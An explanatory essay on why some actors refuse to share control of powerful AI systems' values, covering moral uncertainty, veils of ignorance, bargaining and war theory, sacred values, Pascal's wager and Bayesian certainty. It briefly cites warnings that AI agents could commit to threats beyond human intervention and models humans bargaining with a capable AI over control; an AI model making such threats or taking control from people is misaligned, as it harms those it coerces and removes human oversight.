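# Actors who refuse to share control of AI's values: certainty, absolute stakes and sacred values

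## The case for sharing control of AI's values, and who refuses it

Whoever builds or runs an AI system also decides what it aims at, including which requests it carries out, whose interests it counts and what it treats as a good result. These choices have modest effects in a chatbot, but in the far more capable systems that AI companies are trying to build, they could determine how people use a large part of the world's resources, possibly for a very long time. Control is shared when several parties with different values each determine part of what powerful AI systems aim at. The alternative is sole control by one company, government, movement or person.

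One argument for sharing control of AI's values is that your values may be mistaken and you may not end up in charge, so you do better to agree now on an arrangement that leaves everyone something. This argument is weaker for people who have almost no doubt about their values, who believe so much is at stake (salvation, say) that even a small chance of being right outweighs everything else, or who belong to a religion or movement that forbids the compromise itself. How much of it still applies to them depends on its details.

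### Why control could last, and who holds it now

Those who hold political power have always lost it eventually, because rulers die, heirs quarrel and neighbours invade. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this could change within the lifetimes of people alive today. He lists several events that he thinks are fairly likely and would have extremely persistent effects, including a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

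*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and co-authors, describes how advanced technology could keep totalitarian rulers in power. In the most totalitarian regimes of the last century, Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. None of them fell to protest at home. Advanced technology could prevent both death and invasion from ending a ruler's power. Life extension, or a working copy of the ruler's brain in a computer, could let the ruler govern indefinitely. New weapons or the settlement of space might make defence so much easier than attack that nobody could invade. Automated surveillance and censorship would keep protest weak.

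All of this is a forecast that depends on technology nobody has built. It also doesn't imply a single winner. The same essay cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who in January 2026 gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would arrive in a world of several competing powers. But if each power could hold its share forever, the division between them would still be permanent. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), the alignment researcher Nate Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their own morals in place two thousand years ago. He thinks it would be a tragedy of similar size if a modern society did the same.

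For now, a few companies largely choose AI's values. Althaus and co-authors name OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI as the leaders, all mainly American. Developers can set an AI's values in different ways, but people still make the choice in each case. Anthropic, for example, trains models to follow a written set of principles, a method called Constitutional AI. A developer could instead make an AI do whatever its user currently wants, which would let each user decide. Or it could aim at the user's idealised preferences, meaning what that person would want after learning more and reflecting longer, though much would then depend on who picks the method of idealising.

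### The moral-uncertainty argument

According to the moral-uncertainty argument, you should give other people's values a share because your own may be wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill says that ethics is so hard, and disagreement so wide, that it would be overconfident for anyone, himself included, to claim the correct view. He considers it about equally likely that nothing matters at all and that something does, and he thinks any given philosopher's chance of being right is very low. He proposes treating moral doubt the way people already treat doubt about facts, with expected utility theory. For each option, a person would multiply how good it would be under each moral view by the probability that the view is true, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest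 total.

A toy calculation shows how much sharing this yields. Suppose a party is about to settle how AI will use some large stock of resources. It has credence q (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in its own values, and 1 − q in those of a single rival. It can hand the rival's values a share s of the resources and keep 1 − s. Suppose also that value grows with the square root of the share. The first tenth of the resources then achieves about 32% of what the whole would achieve, while the last tenth adds only about 5%. The expected value of a split is

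q√(1 − s) + (1 − q)√s

Giving the rival slightly more lowers the first term at the rate q/(2√(1 − s)) and raises the second at the rate (1 − q)/(2√s). At the best split these two rates are equal, so s/(1 − s) = ((1 − q)/q)², which rearranges to

s = (1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

The table gives the results, with two other value curves for comparison. The third column shows how much the best split improves on keeping everything, in expectation.

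| Credence in own values (q) | Best share for rival, square-root value | Gain from sharing, square-root value | Best share for rival, logarithmic value | Best share for rival, linear value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | any share is as good |
| 0.6 | 31% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 3.1% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | 0 |
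| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the argument for sharing weakens long before a party is certain of its values. A party that is 80% sure, which is modest by the standards of most creeds, should give its rival a share of about one-seventeenth. It gains so little by sharing that doubt alone no longer justifies the arrangement if negotiating and policing it would use up more than about 3% of the total value.

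How much a party should give a rival depends as much on the shape of the value curve as on q, the party's credence in its own values. If value is linear in the share of resources, so that twice the resources do twice the good, each unit given away loses q and gains 1 − q in expected value, and a party with q above 0.5 should give nothing. If value is logarithmic, so that having nothing is infinitely bad, the party should give the rival a share equal to 1 − q, its credence in the rival's values. This is more generous than the linear case when q is above 0.5, but the rival's share still falls to zero at q = 1.

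Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that self-interested preferences usually run into diminishing returns quickly, while altruistic ones do so slowly and can be linear. Returns on ideological preferences can also diminish slowly or not at all. Althaus and co-authors draw the same contrast, noting that most selfish people would be content with one or two galaxies, whereas a utilitarian regards every unsettled galaxy as a waste. There are exceptions, since someone might want endless blissful copies of himself, but the tendency is a problem for the argument for sharing control. The argument gives the least reason to share to people with large moral ambitions, whose sole control others have most reason to worry about.

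The formula also assumes that both sets of values have equal amounts at stake. If a party instead believes that K times as much is at stake when its own values are right as when the rival's are, the ratio s/(1 − s) becomes ((1 − q)/(Kq))². With K at 100, a party that is only 60% sure of itself should give the rival about 0.004%. But a party that is 80% sure of itself and thinks the rival's values have four times as much at stake should give the rival half. Philosophers have no agreed way of comparing stakes across moral theories, so a party has a lot of freedom to pick the K that suits it.

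A further limit, which MacAskill himself states, is that spreading weight over several moral views is a response to not knowing which is right. He says in the Future of Life Institute interview that, ideally, the wrong views would get no weight and the true one, if there is one, would get all of it. An actor is certain if it gives its own values a probability of one, or so close to one that doubt changes none of its decisions. Such an actor can agree with every step of MacAskill's reasoning and still keep all the control for itself.

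Ordinary people may not be much easier to persuade. Forethought suspects that most would dismiss the idea of reflecting on what is truly good as confused, expect their present views to survive it, or find their more reflective selves alien and undesirable. People generally do not behave as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality. They want more of what they like, including their own power. Forethought's suspicion is not a survey result, but if it is right, many people who have never thought of themselves as certain would also be hard to persuade.

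Soares makes a version of the argument that doesn't involve dividing anything up. He writes that whoever ends up in control should stabilise the situation, then hand the question of the future to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He expects that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. One commenter on his essay objected that no such process is neutral, because every method of developing people's values favours some values over others, and whoever chooses the method also influences the result. Another commenter, defending Soares, said that Catholicism would not survive reflection because it is false. That may be correct, but a Catholic could reasonably decline to call the process sharing when a defender of it expects it to end her faith.

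### Real and assumed ignorance

Philosophers say people are behind a veil of ignorance when they choose rules as if they did not know their own position. In arguments about AI, the phrase can refer to two different situations.

Nobody knows which company, country or movement will end up with the most powerful AI systems. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that agents with different values who compete for power may each do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for winner takes all. For example, if the value a party gets is the square root of its share of resources, a 50% chance of winning everything has an expected value of 0.5. A guaranteed quarter of the resources is worth √0.25, which is also 0.5, so the party should accept any guaranteed share above a quarter. Two equally placed rivals would therefore both prefer any split between 25% and 75%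 to a contest, even before counting what the contest would destroy.

A party can be certain that its god is the true one and still be quite unsure whether it will win. This half of the case for sharing control requires no moral doubt, so it can appeal to people whom the moral-uncertainty argument cannot.

But the argument has limits. By the same calculation, a party with a chance p of winning should accept no share below p². One that is 90% confident of victory will want at least 81%, and one that has already won will want everything. The argument therefore stops working once one party pulls clearly ahead. And for a party whose values are linear in resources, a guaranteed share is worth no more than an equal chance of taking everything, so if two such parties agree about the odds, all they gain from a deal is the resources a contest would have used up or destroyed.

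The other veil is a deliberate pretence. The political philosopher John Rawls asked in 1971 what principles people would choose for their society if they knew neither what place they would occupy in it nor what moral beliefs they would hold. Nobody in that position can tilt the rules in his own favour, and so Rawls took the resulting principles to be fair. (Religious liberty was one of the things he used the device to defend.)

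In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed applying Rawls's veil of ignorance to AI by asking what principles people would choose to regulate the technology if they did not know who they were or what they believed. He argued that even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason, because people reasonably hold different beliefs about value. So building AI around it would mean imposing it on those who disagree. Gabriel concluded that we should look for principles that people with conflicting beliefs could accept as fair. He suggested the veil as one way to find them, along with existing agreement on human rights and procedures such as voting.

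His answers are tentative, partly because a personal assistant, a company's product and a system that helps run a welfare state may each need different rules. He thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe against accident and misuse, and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He also expects, with less confidence, that they would want opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, because they wouldn't know how rich they were. In the strongest version of this objection, AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the worst-off people in the world.

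MacAskill draws a different conclusion from a similar thought experiment. He says in the Future of Life Institute interview that rational, self-interested agents who did not know who they would be in society would choose to maximise the sum of everyone's preferences. That rule permits large inequalities as long as the total is higher. So people who accept the veil of ignorance can still disagree about what follows from it.

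Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people do not know their own moral beliefs. A devout person may reply that this is the most important knowledge she has, and that she has no reason to trust rules made by people who have forgotten it. Gabriel does not try to show that her beliefs are false. His argument appeals to fairness, which will persuade her only if she already thinks she owes fairness to unbelievers, as many devout people do. But she can refuse to imagine herself behind the veil, whereas the uncertainty about who will win is real and nobody can opt out of it.

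### Who refuses

The moral-uncertainty argument gives an actor who is certain no reason to share control. Althaus and co-authors quote a slogan of the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, that described its leadership as "an organization that cannot make mistakes". Someone who literally believes this has q = 1, and more evidence will not help, because under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a belief held with probability one stays at one. Forethought describes milder cases, in which people would welcome moral reflection so long as it could not depart from certain starting beliefs, such as a particular religious view. They resemble politicians, who pick advisers that share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out.

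Other parties refuse because of what they think is at stake. They may give one good lexical priority over another, meaning that no amount of the lesser makes up for any loss of the greater. Heaven and hell are the plainest example, since no finite benefit from a compromise can compensate for an eternity of torment. According to Althaus and co-authors, interviews with failed suicide bombers suggest that many of them literally believed in both places and acted on that belief. A person with such stakes does not need to be certain to refuse. As K in the formula above grows without limit while the rival's stakes stay finite, the rival's best share goes to zero whether q is 0.99 or 0.01.

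Other people refuse because their religion or ideology forbids such a bargain. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary benefits. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is the holiest site in Judaism and also holds the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam. When both sides consider their claim to sovereignty over the site sacred, there may be no way to divide it that both would accept. A leader who seeks compromise can be in danger from his own side. In 1995, the Jewish extremist Yigal Amir assassinated Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, who favored compromise.

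Althaus and co-authors reason that a value which admits no trade-offs is in effect infinitely valuable, which would make a sacred value a case of lexical priority. This seems too quick. A woman may refuse to sell her parents' grave without believing that it outweighs everything else in the world. She objects to selling it, so a bigger offer will not help, but an arrangement that she does not regard as a sale might. Someone who gave the same grave lexical priority would care only about what happens to it, not about whether the arrangement was called a sale.

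### Two meanings of fanaticism, and conviction

The word "fanatic" has two separate meanings in this literature, and neither fits everyone who refuses to share control of AI's values.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines ideological fanatics by three traits: they are absolutely certain about both facts and morals, they divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and they are willing to use any means, including brutal violence. Each trait comes in degrees, and the most dangerous form of fanaticism requires a high level of all three. The essay imagines a "Bayesian Nazi" who has the hatred but holds his beliefs as probabilities, so he could still change his mind. A person who doesn't hate an out-group has no motive for mass harm, and one who does won't act on that hatred unless he is ready to use violence.

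In decision theory, expected-value fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of a modest one. An expected-value fanatic would take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives over a certainty of saving a hundred, because the gamble saves a thousand lives in expectation. She need not hate anyone or approve of violence, and she may well be less certain than anyone around her. Her behaviour towards rivals is hard to predict. She may refuse to share control because her own values could produce something enormously good, but if a rival's values could produce something far better, by the same reasoning she should hand over nearly everything.

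Strong conviction alone does not meet the definition. Althaus and co-authors give the example of Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time. He remained open to evidence, sought coalitions across racial lines and explicitly opposed violence, so he met no part of the definition. The distinction is less clear than it appears from this example. The same essay cites a 2005 finding by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues that stronger moral conviction leads to less tolerance and cooperation.

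Most refusers probably fall between King and the Khmer Rouge. Althaus and co-authors put religious traditionalists in a "vast middle ground", along with hyper-partisan activists and conspiracy theorists. A monk who is certain of his creed, will not bargain over it and wishes his neighbours well has only one of the three traits. He might turn down a share in a settlement over AI, but he is no danger to the people who accept one, whereas a cynical general with no creed might sign the settlement and then break it.

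## The view that refusing to share can be rational

A person who is certain of her values can refuse to share control without making a logical error. As she sees it, giving a rival's values a share would only help spread mistaken values. She also doesn't need to choose from behind a veil of ignorance, just as a doctor who knows which of two bottles holds poison has no reason to prescribe as if she didn't know.

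The literary theorist Stanley Fish gave a fuller version of this reply in *Why We Can’t All Just Get Along*, a 1996 essay for the religious magazine First Things. He begins with Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where neither Adam nor Satan can remember how he came to exist. Adam concludes that some great maker created him, and Satan concludes that he made himself. Neither conclusion follows from anything they have seen, because each has to start reasoning from a premise he can't prove. Fish thinks everyone has to do this, including the liberal who is proud of his open mind. In his view, a Christian who will not treat the resurrection as an open question is reasoning as well as anyone else, from a different starting point.

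Fish concludes that a believer concedes too much when she asks for a fair hearing. He criticises the law professor Michael McConnell, who had complained that officials kept religion out of public debates that welcomed every other worldview. In Fish's view, McConnell might win religion a seat at "liberalism's table", but a creed would be treated there as one more opinion. Fish thinks a person of real conviction should want to defeat liberalism. A scheme for sharing control of AI would treat a believer's faith much as liberalism does. It would give her faith some weight based on how many people held it or how powerful they were, regardless of whether it was true.

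Some believers did not welcome this defence. A few months later, First Things (1996) printed a letter from a reader who suspected that Fish was less interested in making believers intolerant than in persuading others that believers already were, which would give unbelievers an excuse not to tolerate them. The magazine also ran a reply to Fish titled *Why We Can Get Along*.

Even if Fish is right about belief, his conclusion doesn't follow. He shows at most that a believer need not accept her opponents' premises. Whether she should try to defeat her opponents also depends on her chance of winning and on what the fight would destroy, and she can consider both without questioning her creed.

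### What a contest for control is worth

Suppose two parties can either agree to divide control of AI or compete for all of it. Each would have a 50% chance of winning, and the contest (such as a war or a reckless race to build the first very powerful system) would destroy 20% of the prize.

A party can be certain of its values and still prefer a deal to a contest. If it gets twice as much value from twice the resources, a 50% chance of winning 80% of them is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to it. It should therefore accept any guaranteed share above 40%, even if it regards everything the rival does with the rest as worthless. If its value instead grows with the square root of its share, the contest is worth 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45. A guaranteed 20% would give it the same value, so it should accept any share above that.

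The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this reasoning to ask why states ever fight. He imagines two people who can divide $100 between them, or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Each can expect $30 on average from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and the two sides' costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it exists because fighting wastes something the two sides could have shared.

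The range can disappear if the parties disagree about the odds. In the example, two parties with linear value who each put their own chance of winning at 60% would each demand 48%, and they could still agree. At 70% they would each demand 56%, and they couldn't. A believer who is sure that her god will give her victory will hold out for 80%. Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information would arrive at the same estimate. So when both expect to win, either one knows something the other doesn't, or someone is making a mistake, such as believing nationalist rhetoric about their own soldiers' courage. The believer could be wrong about her chance of winning even if her creed is true.

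Parties also have reasons to mislead each other. A party that would settle for 21% can do better by pretending that it needs 45%, or that its cause allows no compromise. Fearon thinks talking may not solve this, because each side knows the other gains by exaggerating, and the only convincing way to prove resolve may be to run a real risk of war. So when a movement declares that it will never share power, an outsider can't immediately tell whether it is bluffing.

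Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that theories that blame war on misunderstanding give a strange account of 1939. Britain had been very unsure about Hitler's aims, but it became steadily more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give, and that confidence made war more likely. The war did not happen because Britain misjudged his aims and offered too little. Better information about a rival helps prevent war only if there is some deal that both sides would accept.

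Fearon's result also assumes that both sides lose something by fighting. He sets aside states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics may welcome conflict. Suppose a party with linear value thinks a holy war is worth an extra 15% of the prize, whatever the result, and so demands 55% instead of 40%. It could still make a deal with an ordinary party that would accept 40%, but not with another party like itself, because their demands would add up to more than the whole prize.

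### Values that cannot be divided

Fearon also assumes that the parties would rather have a guaranteed half than an even chance of everything. He compares a leader who prefers the gamble to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, though he allows that Hitler may have been one. But an actor with ideological ambitions could easily prefer the gamble if its creed can do far more when it governs nearly everyone. Suppose value grows with the square of the share. The contest is then worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, the same as a guaranteed 57%. Two such parties could not agree on any split, because no split gives both of them 57%.

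In the extreme case, a value is all-or-nothing, which means it is worthless unless its holder has sole control. A movement that wants a world in which no unbeliever holds power gets nothing from controlling 99% of it. Fearon describes an issue as indivisible if it allows only a few outcomes and none of them is better for both sides than fighting. His examples are abortion and the choice of which prince takes the Spanish throne, though neither fully convinces him. He argues that most disputes involve several things at once, so there is usually something to trade. One side can pay the other, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families in Sicily apparently did to share out construction contracts.

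Payment will not work on a party that cares enough about control itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which models bargaining between humans and an AI, gives an exact condition. The humans put a weight c on having control and 1 − c on what they consume. They start with full control and a level of consumption worth v₀, and having all the resources would be worth v(1). No payment can then make up for losing all control if

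(1 − c)(v(1) − v₀) < c

If consumption is worth between 0 and 1 and the humans start at 0.5, they will refuse every such payment once c is above one-third. A church or a government could meet the same condition. Such a party won't sell all its control, but it might agree to keep half.

Fearon remarks that nobody would have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, reigning in alternate years, because it would have violated too many conventions. Taking turns with AI faces a more basic obstacle, since whoever went first might be able to prevent a second turn.

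The remaining option is to draw lots, and Powell argues that because of it, indivisibility never explains a war by itself. Fighting over something indivisible is already a lottery, and one that damages the prize. In the example, the contest gives each party a 50% chance of winning a damaged prize, while a coin toss would give each the same chance of winning an undamaged one. More generally, a party that would win with probability p expects p(1 − d) from a contest that destroys a fraction d of the prize, and p from a draw at the same odds that destroys nothing. The argument also applies to the gamblers with squared value, for whom a coin toss is worth 0.5 and the contest only 0.32.

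Powell's argument works only if both sides care about the destruction. An all-or-nothing party might care only about who rules, not how much is left to rule. It would then see a fair coin toss and the contest as equally good. It should accept a lottery that gives it at least a 0.5 chance of winning, but a fair lottery gives it no positive reason to make peace. If it also cares about the damage, in proportion to how much is lost, it should accept any chance above 0.4.

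A deal may be possible even if only the all-or-nothing party's rival minds the losses from a fight. If the rival's value grows with the square root of what it controls, it would accept a lottery for full control that gave it at least a 45% chance of winning. The two could then agree on any lottery that gave the all-or-nothing party a 50% to 55% chance.

### Why a lottery over control may fail

The rival with square-root value would make a large sacrifice by agreeing to a coin toss for the whole prize. The toss is worth only 0.5 to it, while half the prize for certain is worth 0.71. It would agree only because the other side had ruled out everything better. Other groups would face the same risk, even if they never wanted a contest and would have been content with a small share.

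Losing may also be much worse than getting nothing. In the calculations so far, losing is worth zero, but under a regime like the Khmer Rouge the loser might face prison or death. If losing is as bad as total victory is good, a coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to the party with square-root value. That is still slightly better than the contest, where losing is equally bad, but worse than any secure share, however small. The loss might also be permanent in a draw for control of AI, unlike in an election, where the loser can stand again.

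People who already have some power will compare the lottery with keeping what they have. A group that values a share at its square root and has a secure 30% (worth 0.55 to it) would turn down the toss unless it expected an attack. This makes an offer to draw lots hard to distinguish from a threat.

Even if everyone agreed to the draw, they would have to make the loser respect the result. Powell compares the problem to a business dispute. Both sides save money by going to arbitration, but only if it is binding, because otherwise the loser can go to court. In the example, a party with linear value that loses the toss gets nothing by keeping its word and expects 0.4 from fighting, so it will fight if it still can. An even split is much more stable, because a side that broke the agreement would give up 50% for a contest worth 40%. As long as the parties are evenly matched, they can keep to the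 split without an outside authority.

A split may not survive a change in the balance of power. Powell considers a party that expects its rival's chance of winning a fight to rise by Δ. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening party does better to fight at once whenever Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 20% of the prize, the condition holds for any rise of more than 25 percentage points. Suppose the rival's chance will go from 50% to 80%. The rival will then be able to demand 64%, leaving the weakening party with 36%, when it could expect 40% by fighting now. The rival may promise not to use its new strength, but nothing forces it to keep that promise. A party can therefore be willing to share in principle and still rationally refuse, because it doesn't believe that its share will last.

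Forethought suggests that superintelligent systems could enable "iron-clad contracts" between people who don't trust each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also treats the power to make commitments as a natural remedy for distrust, but warns that AI agents could use it to commit to threats as well as bargains. Their commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, and rival parties might rush to make incompatible ones. To enforce a lottery over total control, a system would have to be able to install the winner against the loser's resistance. Such a system would already be the most powerful thing in the world, so the parties would have to agree on who builds it before they could hold the draw.

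### Absolute priorities, local and universal

A party that gives one sacred good lexical priority may still share control of AI's values. Whether it does depends mostly on where that good lies.

A local commitment is one that its holder can meet within its own share. For example, a monastic order might care above all about keeping its valley and worshipping there undisturbed. If it joins the contest, it has a 50% chance of keeping the valley. If a settlement gives it 1% of the world's resources, including the valley, and is 90% likely to hold, the order should accept. The size of the share hardly matters. The order would refuse 70% of the world without the valley, and it would also refuse 99% of the world with the valley if the treaty had only a 40% chance of lasting. Such a party can be satisfied with very few resources, but it will want strong guarantees. If two parties need the same valley,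 they again face a gamble over who gets it.

A universal commitment applies to everyone's share. Suppose a movement believes that nobody anywhere may worship false gods, and that a world with one forbidden temple is as bad as a world with a million. Controlling 99% of the resources is worth nothing to this movement if there are temples in the remaining 1%. By its own values it should fight, because it has a 50% chance of getting what it wants in the contest and no chance if it accepts a share. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls preferences that could work this way "fussy", because those who hold them may regard almost every possible arrangement of matter as immoral, including ones full of flourishing lives.

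A movement whose commitment covers everyone can still have reason to make a deal. If it thinks that each forbidden temple is a separate wrong, and that fewer are better, it will value every region it governs and bargain much as a party with linear value does. The other parties might also agree to ban the temples everywhere, if none of them cares much about building any. To justify refusing every share, the movement has to believe both that its rule applies to the whole world and that partial success is worthless.

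### Infinite stakes

The most famous argument from an infinite good is Pascal's wager. If God would reward believers with infinite happiness, even a small probability that he exists gives belief an infinite expected value, since any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinite. Disbelief has only a finite expected value, so Pascal concluded that a rational person should try to believe. Refusing to share control for the sake of heaven seems to rest on the same reasoning.

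Alan Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) shows that the wager fails even if one grants all of Pascal's premises. Instead of choosing to believe in God, someone could toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinite, so the coin toss has the same expected value as belief. So does believing only if a lottery ticket wins. Whatever a person does, there is some chance that she will end up believing, so every action, even having a beer, has infinite expected value. Decision theory then can't recommend any action over another, which Hájek takes as proof that it can't use infinity in this simple way.

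The same problem affects the argument for refusing to share. Suppose the believer has a 50% chance of securing the infinite good if she fights for sole control, and a 10% chance if she shares, because her missionaries can still persuade the others. Both options have infinite expected value, so comparing their expected values gives her no reason to fight. It also gives her no reason to prefer either option to surrender, as long as surrender leaves any chance of securing the good.

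This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a rival's best share fell to zero as the party's own stakes grew without limit. That calculation assumed that the great good grows with the resources devoted to it. But if salvation requires only that people be free to worship, a believer loses none of it when a rival takes most of the galaxies.

Philosophers have tried to rescue the wager. *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* defends it against the coin-toss objection, and Paul Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, responds to Hájek with a theory of relative utilities. Hájek discusses a simple repair by George Schlesinger, which is to choose the action most likely to obtain the prize when several have infinite expected value. He also constructs versions of the wager that build this rule into the values. In one, each option gets a heavenly score, which is the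 probability of salvation, and a separate score for earthly value. A person picks the option with the higher heavenly score and uses the earthly score only to break a tie.

This is lexical priority in mathematical form, and it does give a believer a way to choose. She should share if sharing makes the sacred good more likely, and refuse if refusing does. If the contest gives her a 50% chance and a settlement gives her 51%, she should settle, even if the settlement leaves her poor. If the settlement gives her only 49%, she should fight, even if the contest would kill billions of people. Because her choice depends entirely on a forecast, a difference of two percentage points can turn a very peaceful actor into a ruthless one.

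Her doubts about her creed don't affect whether she should fight or settle. If her credence in it is q, fighting has a heavenly score of q × 0.5 and settling has a score of q × 0.51, so settling is better whether q is 1 or one in a million. The moral-uncertainty argument therefore has no effect on her, at least while she thinks that no rival creed offers a comparable good. But information about the contest can change her mind. If she learned that she had a 5% chance of winning and a 10% chance of converting the world by persuasion, she would have a decisive reason to share, even if her commitment is universal.

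It also matters how a missionary counts the souls she saves. For Pascal, adding one to infinity changes nothing, so by his arithmetic a settlement that saves one village is as good as a victory that saves the world. Most missionaries would find this absurd and would want to save as many souls as possible. Suppose that a missionary ranks options by the expected number of souls saved, that she can save everyone in the territory her side governs, and that fighting would kill a fifth of the population before she reached them. Winning would save 80% of souls and losing would save none, so at even odds she expects to save 40% by fighting. She should therefore accept any settlement that gives her side more than 40% of the population. A party with linear value and no religion would do the same, so putting souls above everything else doesn't make her harder to bargain with.

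### When the agreement itself is forbidden

All of these parties judge an agreement by its results, but others believe that the agreement itself is wrong. Someone whose religion forbids any treaty with unbelievers may reject a treaty that would give her 90% of the world and choose a contest that she expects to give her 40%. Showing her the calculation won't change her mind, because she already knows that the treaty would turn out better. Her refusal is no more obviously irrational than refusing to sell a parent's grave.

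But a rule against signing treaties doesn't require her to attack unbelievers, so she might live beside them for centuries without ever agreeing to do so. The others could then leave her a share without asking her to endorse the arrangement. This would not work with someone whose creed also requires her to conquer them.

A party's followers can also prohibit sharing. Fearon believes that when an issue seems indivisible, the cause is often domestic politics more than the issue itself. Modern leaders find it far harder to divide and trade territory than seventeenth-century princes did, partly because of the rise of nationalism. A leader who would gladly take half may know that her own side would remove her for it. Refusing is then rational for her, even if nearly everyone she leads would be better off with the deal.

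### Which refusals are rational

The table shows the least that each kind of party should accept if the contest destroys 20% of the prize and the party has a 50% or 90% chance of winning.

| Party | Least share, 50% chance of winning | Least share, 90% chance of winning | Least odds in a lottery, 50% chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear value | 40% | 72% | 40% |
| Square-root value | 20% | 65% | 45% |
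| Squared value | 57% | 76% | 32% |
| All-or-nothing, indifferent to damage | none | none | 50% |
| Lexical, local commitment | any size, if the sacred good is at least 50% safe | any size, if the sacred good is at least 90% safe | 50% |
| Lexical, universal commitment that a share cannot advance | none | none | 50% |
| Forbidden to agree | none | none | none |

Certainty alone doesn't justify any of these refusals. A party that is sure of its values and turns down half the prize in an even contest is making a mistake by its own standards, unless it has some other reason to refuse, such as valuing only total control, expecting the settlement to collapse, or having a rule against settling. Infinite stakes justify refusal only if the party ranks options by how likely they are to secure its sacred good and sharing would make that good less likely.

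Refusal is most defensible when a party is already close to winning or has good reason to expect betrayal. Neither reason requires unusual values, religious belief or great ambition. An all-or-nothing party can also rationally refuse every share, but to turn down a fair and enforceable lottery as well, it needs a further reason, such as a belief that its real chance of winning is higher than the lottery's odds. Only a party that thinks agreement itself is wrong can reject every offer regardless of the odds, and the strength of its position depends entirely on its case for that rule.

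## The view that certainty and infinite stakes are mistakes

An actor who refuses to share control can reason well from her beliefs and still be wrong to hold them. Critics may say that no contested creed deserves complete certainty, or that she has overlooked the other creeds that claim infinite stakes. Some think she would give up her absolute commitments if she understood the facts better.

### Why nobody can learn from probability one

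The formula for Bayes's rule shows why a belief held with probability one never moves. Suppose a believer starts with credence q in her creed and then sees new evidence. The evidence has probability a if the creed is true and b if it is false. Her new credence should be

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

When q is 1, the second term in the denominator is zero, so the answer is 1 whatever she saw, unless the evidence was impossible under the creed. In that case the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

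The difference between certainty and near-certainty is therefore large. Suppose several believers see an event that is a million times more likely if their creed is false than if it is true. A believer who was 99% sure of the creed should now be about 0.01% sure. One who had allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of error should still be 99.9% sure, but a second event of the same kind should lower her confidence to 0.1%. A believer who had assigned the creed a probability of one would still be certain after a thousand such events.

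In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan mentions a common view that only logical contradictions deserve probability zero. If that is right, only logical truths deserve probability one. Creeds that depend on what a prophet heard or where history is heading are not logical truths, so they would not deserve probability one.

A believer can reply that some Bayesians require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* entry notes that, on this view, an atheist who gives God a probability of zero breaks no rule of rationality. By the same reasoning, a believer who gives God a probability of one breaks no rule either. To show that her certainty is a mistake, a critic has to go beyond Bayes's rule and add that people should leave themselves room to learn. That seems reasonable, since two parties who are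 completely certain of incompatible creeds can't both be right, and no evidence could show the mistaken one its error.

The critic also gains little if the believer's confidence only drops from 100% to 99%. With square-root value, she then does best by giving a rival a 0.01% share. To persuade her to share a substantial amount, he needs an argument that lowers her confidence much further.

### Disagreement with people who know as much

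Disagreement might give someone reason to be less certain. The philosopher David Christensen gives the standard example. Some friends split a restaurant bill, and one of them works out in his head that each person owes $43. Another, who has been right just as often in the past, gets $45. Both were very confident, but Christensen thinks each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely, at least until they check with a calculator.

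Philosophers call this the Equal Weight View. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement, it combines three claims about epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to judge a question. A peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. That reason is as strong as the one your own opinion gives you for thinking you are right. And you can't dismiss the peer's opinion on grounds that depend on the disputed question. For example, the man who got $43 may discount his friend's answer because she has been drinking, but not on the grounds that $43 is correct.

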